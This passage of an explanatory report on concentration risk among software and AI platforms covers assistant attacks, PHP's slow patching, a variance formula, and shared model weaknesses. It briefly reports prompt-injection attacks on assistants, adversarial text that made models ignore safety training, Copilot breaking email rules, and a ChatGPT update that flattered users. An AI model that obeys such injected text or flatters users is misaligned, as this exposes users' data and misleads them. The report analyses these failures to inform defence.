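| Hidden page text in Comet | Users of Perplexity's browser | Shown by researchers | First fix in two days; gaps remained in late August 2025 |
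| Gemini panel in Chrome | Users with a malicious extension | Shown by researchers | October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Link to consumer Copilot | Users who clicked on it | Shown by researchers | August 2025 to January 2026 |
| Confidential emails in Copilot | Businesses with rules on such emails | Copilot broke the rules in normal use | January to February 2026 |

The absence of known victims is encouraging, but successful attacks could have gone unnoticed. CrowdStrike's failure was obvious within minutes because screens went blue, whereas a theft through an assistant might produce only a slightly odd answer. With ShadowLeak, OpenAI was best placed to search for past attacks, and its customers had to rely on its findings.

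### How PHP was repaired

A component can also be shared without one company controlling it. About 70% of websites use PHP, a free programming language. In October 2026, its maintainers repaired two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the delay. A developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to attack it. Every fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree on one. The foundation calls this "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The maintainers released the fix 71 days later.

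They gave it to the largest hosting companies before the public, and Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks this helped prevent mass attacks. But details leaked the day before the release, and Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The early attempt suggests someone had stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

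Accounts of the damage differ. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) has a headline about an attack that "ravages servers", while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and Whittaker describe milder effects. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The flaws were hard to exploit, though the difficulty varied by server. On one common set-up an attacker could get in before the website's own code ran, while on another the attack had to go through that code. These differences between servers probably gave some protection.

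After the fix came out, website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the new version. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours, helped by a list he already had of what each server ran. The maintainers no longer supported versions 8.1 and older, and published only minimal source code corrections for the newest three of those. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete October fix.

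PHP's small team produced a fix ten weeks after somebody showed a working attack, while Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. But Microsoft's fix reached every customer as soon as it was ready, and some old websites will probably never get PHP's. Central control helped Microsoft deliver its fix, but there is no sign in these two cases that it helped develop one.

### The arithmetic of concentration

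Splitting up a market does not by itself make the average user safer. Suppose each platform has the same chance, p, of a serious failure in any given year, and a failure hits all of its users. The expected fraction of all users hit is then the sum of each platform's share of users multiplied by p. Because the shares add up to 1, that sum is p, whether there is one platform or a hundred.

It does change how far a single year can depart from the average. The usual measure is the variance. Each platform contributes s²p(1 − p) to it, and each pair of platforms contributes twice the product of their shares, multiplied by r·p(1 − p). Here r is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If H is the sum of the squared shares, the whole adds up to:

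variance = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)]

Economists use H to measure market concentration. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is a share of users. With p at 1%, the standard deviation is as follows.

| Market | H | r | Standard deviation | Chance that everyone is hit in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 1 | None | 9.9% | 1% |
| Two independent platforms, 60/40 | 0.52 | 0 | 7.2% | 0.01% |
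| Ten equal, independent platforms | 0.10 | 0 | 3.1% | Practically none |
| Ten equal platforms, closely linked | 0.10 | 0.8 | 9.0% | About 0.8% |

The final figure assumes that in eight years out of ten a shared component determines whether all ten platforms fail, and that in the other two they fail independently. Under this assumption, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is almost as high as the chance that a single platform fails, and about 80 times the chance that two independent platforms both fail.

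So the number of brands is a poor guide to safety. Apple's models for Siri learned from Gemini, and Copilot has run largely on the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT. These four assistants may therefore behave more like two if the weakness is in the models. The grouping could be quite different for an outage at a cloud company. To estimate r, a regulator would need to know which models, cloud hosts and safety filters each product uses, and companies do not routinely publish all of this.

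The spread matters only if one large failure is worse than several small ones with the same total number of victims. This is clearly true for hospitals, because patients can go elsewhere when one hospital's computers fail but not when the whole city's do. If damage grew with the square of the share of users hit, a single platform would cause about nine times as much damage on average as ten equal, independent ones. The case is weaker for a leak of private messages, because each victim loses about as much whether or not others are also victims.

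### Are large platforms safer?

The formula gives every platform the same p, which favors the small ones because a large company can pay for security staff, outside audits and constant testing. Suppose ten small platforms each had a 3% chance of failing and the two large ones each had a 1% chance. Failures at the small platforms would affect three times as many people on average. If damage grew in proportion to the number of victims, the two large platforms would be the better choice. If it grew with the square of that number, the small ones would be slightly better until their risk reached nearly 4%.

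Nobody has measured p well enough to say which of these cases is closest to the truth. PHP is evidence that small, poorly funded teams struggle. CrowdStrike was well funded and specialised in security, yet it had no staged release for the files it sent out several times a day. Large platforms also attract more attackers, because one working attack reaches more people.

The other argument for large platforms is that they can fix a flaw for every user at once, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. The same reach allowed one bad CrowdStrike file to crash 8.5 million machines. Staged releases remove much of this danger. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed.

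Delaying an update is riskier when it fixes a security flaw, because attackers can study a published patch to find out what it repairs. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attempts against PHP began shortly after the October release. A company that fixes an assistant on its own servers gives attackers no patch to study and can extend the fix from 1% of users to all of them within hours. This is probably the best argument for centralised assistants, though it applies less to models that run on the phone.

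### From Windows to shared models

Security researchers had this debate about Windows in 2003. That September, a few weeks after the Blaster worm spread through Windows machines, Dan Geer and six other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They compared computing to farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop. They argued that one attack could work nearly everywhere because nearly everyone ran Windows, and that Microsoft made it hard to leave by tying its products together. They wanted governments to make Microsoft support other systems and to limit critical industries' reliance on any single system. A trade group that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper. Geer's employer, which did business with Microsoft, parted ways with him almost immediately.

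In the most useful reply, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued in 2009 that configuring one kind of system correctly is easier than configuring several, and that software can supply the missing variety automatically. Modern operating systems, for example, place a program's parts at different points in memory each time it runs, so an attack that depends on knowing their location fails on most machines. On this view, people can keep the savings of a single system and avoid much of the danger.

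The CrowdStrike outage is consistent with both positions. Macs and Linux machines kept working, as Geer would have expected. But 99% of Windows users did not have the shared component behind the outage, so limiting Windows' market share would have been an indirect remedy. Random memory layouts would not have helped, because they protect against attackers and the outage was an accident.

AI researchers first worried more about shared judgement than shared crashes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that employers who all screen applicants with the same algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. The next year, Rishi Bommasani and others examined how sharing an algorithm affects applicants. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can try another, but if every employer uses the same model, she may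 be rejected everywhere. They found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people more often.

Later work suggests that even separate models make many of the same errors. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, then, p may fall while r rises. The 60% cannot be used directly in the formula, though, because it measures wrong test answers rather than hijacked agents.

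Evidence on attacks is more mixed. In 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and others developed text that made small open-weight models ignore their safety training, then tried it on commercial models. It worked about half the time on GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. They suspected that it carried over to OpenAI's models partly because one of the small models had learned from ChatGPT's answers. If that is right, an attacker might be able to develop such text on a model that learned from Gemini and use it on Gemini, or the reverse, and a model with a different training history can offer real protection.

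A platform could use that difference by having another developer's model check its agent's actions, a rough equivalent of Birman and Schneider's automatic variety. It would need to choose the checker carefully, because Shashwat Goel and others found in 2025 that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. A checker from the same family as the agent may miss the same tricks, and a contract between two brands doesn't guarantee that their underlying models differ.

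### When the company's decision is the fault

A platform can also fail its users by doing what its owner has decided. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter people and encourage their bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. It had first tried the new version on a small group of users, who liked it. A staged release catches crashes because everyone notices them, but it can miss flattery because users may be pleased by it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its other results.

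Someone without authorisation can also change what a company sends to its users. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing company networks, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, so a short trial on a few machines would have shown no problem. In May 2025, according to xAI, someone changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, and the chatbot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, which lets outsiders notice later changes. An agent's owner could do the same and require a second person to approve any change that reaches all users.

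Such measures do little when a government wants the change. Apple removed ICEBlock on the day the attorney general demanded it, and a similar demand to the owner of an agent platform could stop every user's agent from helping with some lawful activity. Competition offers less protection against government pressure than against software faults. Apple and Google have separate operating systems and engineers, yet both removed the tactical voting app in Russia when the authorities threatened their staff. For that kind of failure, r is close to 1 because the same government can pressure both platforms.
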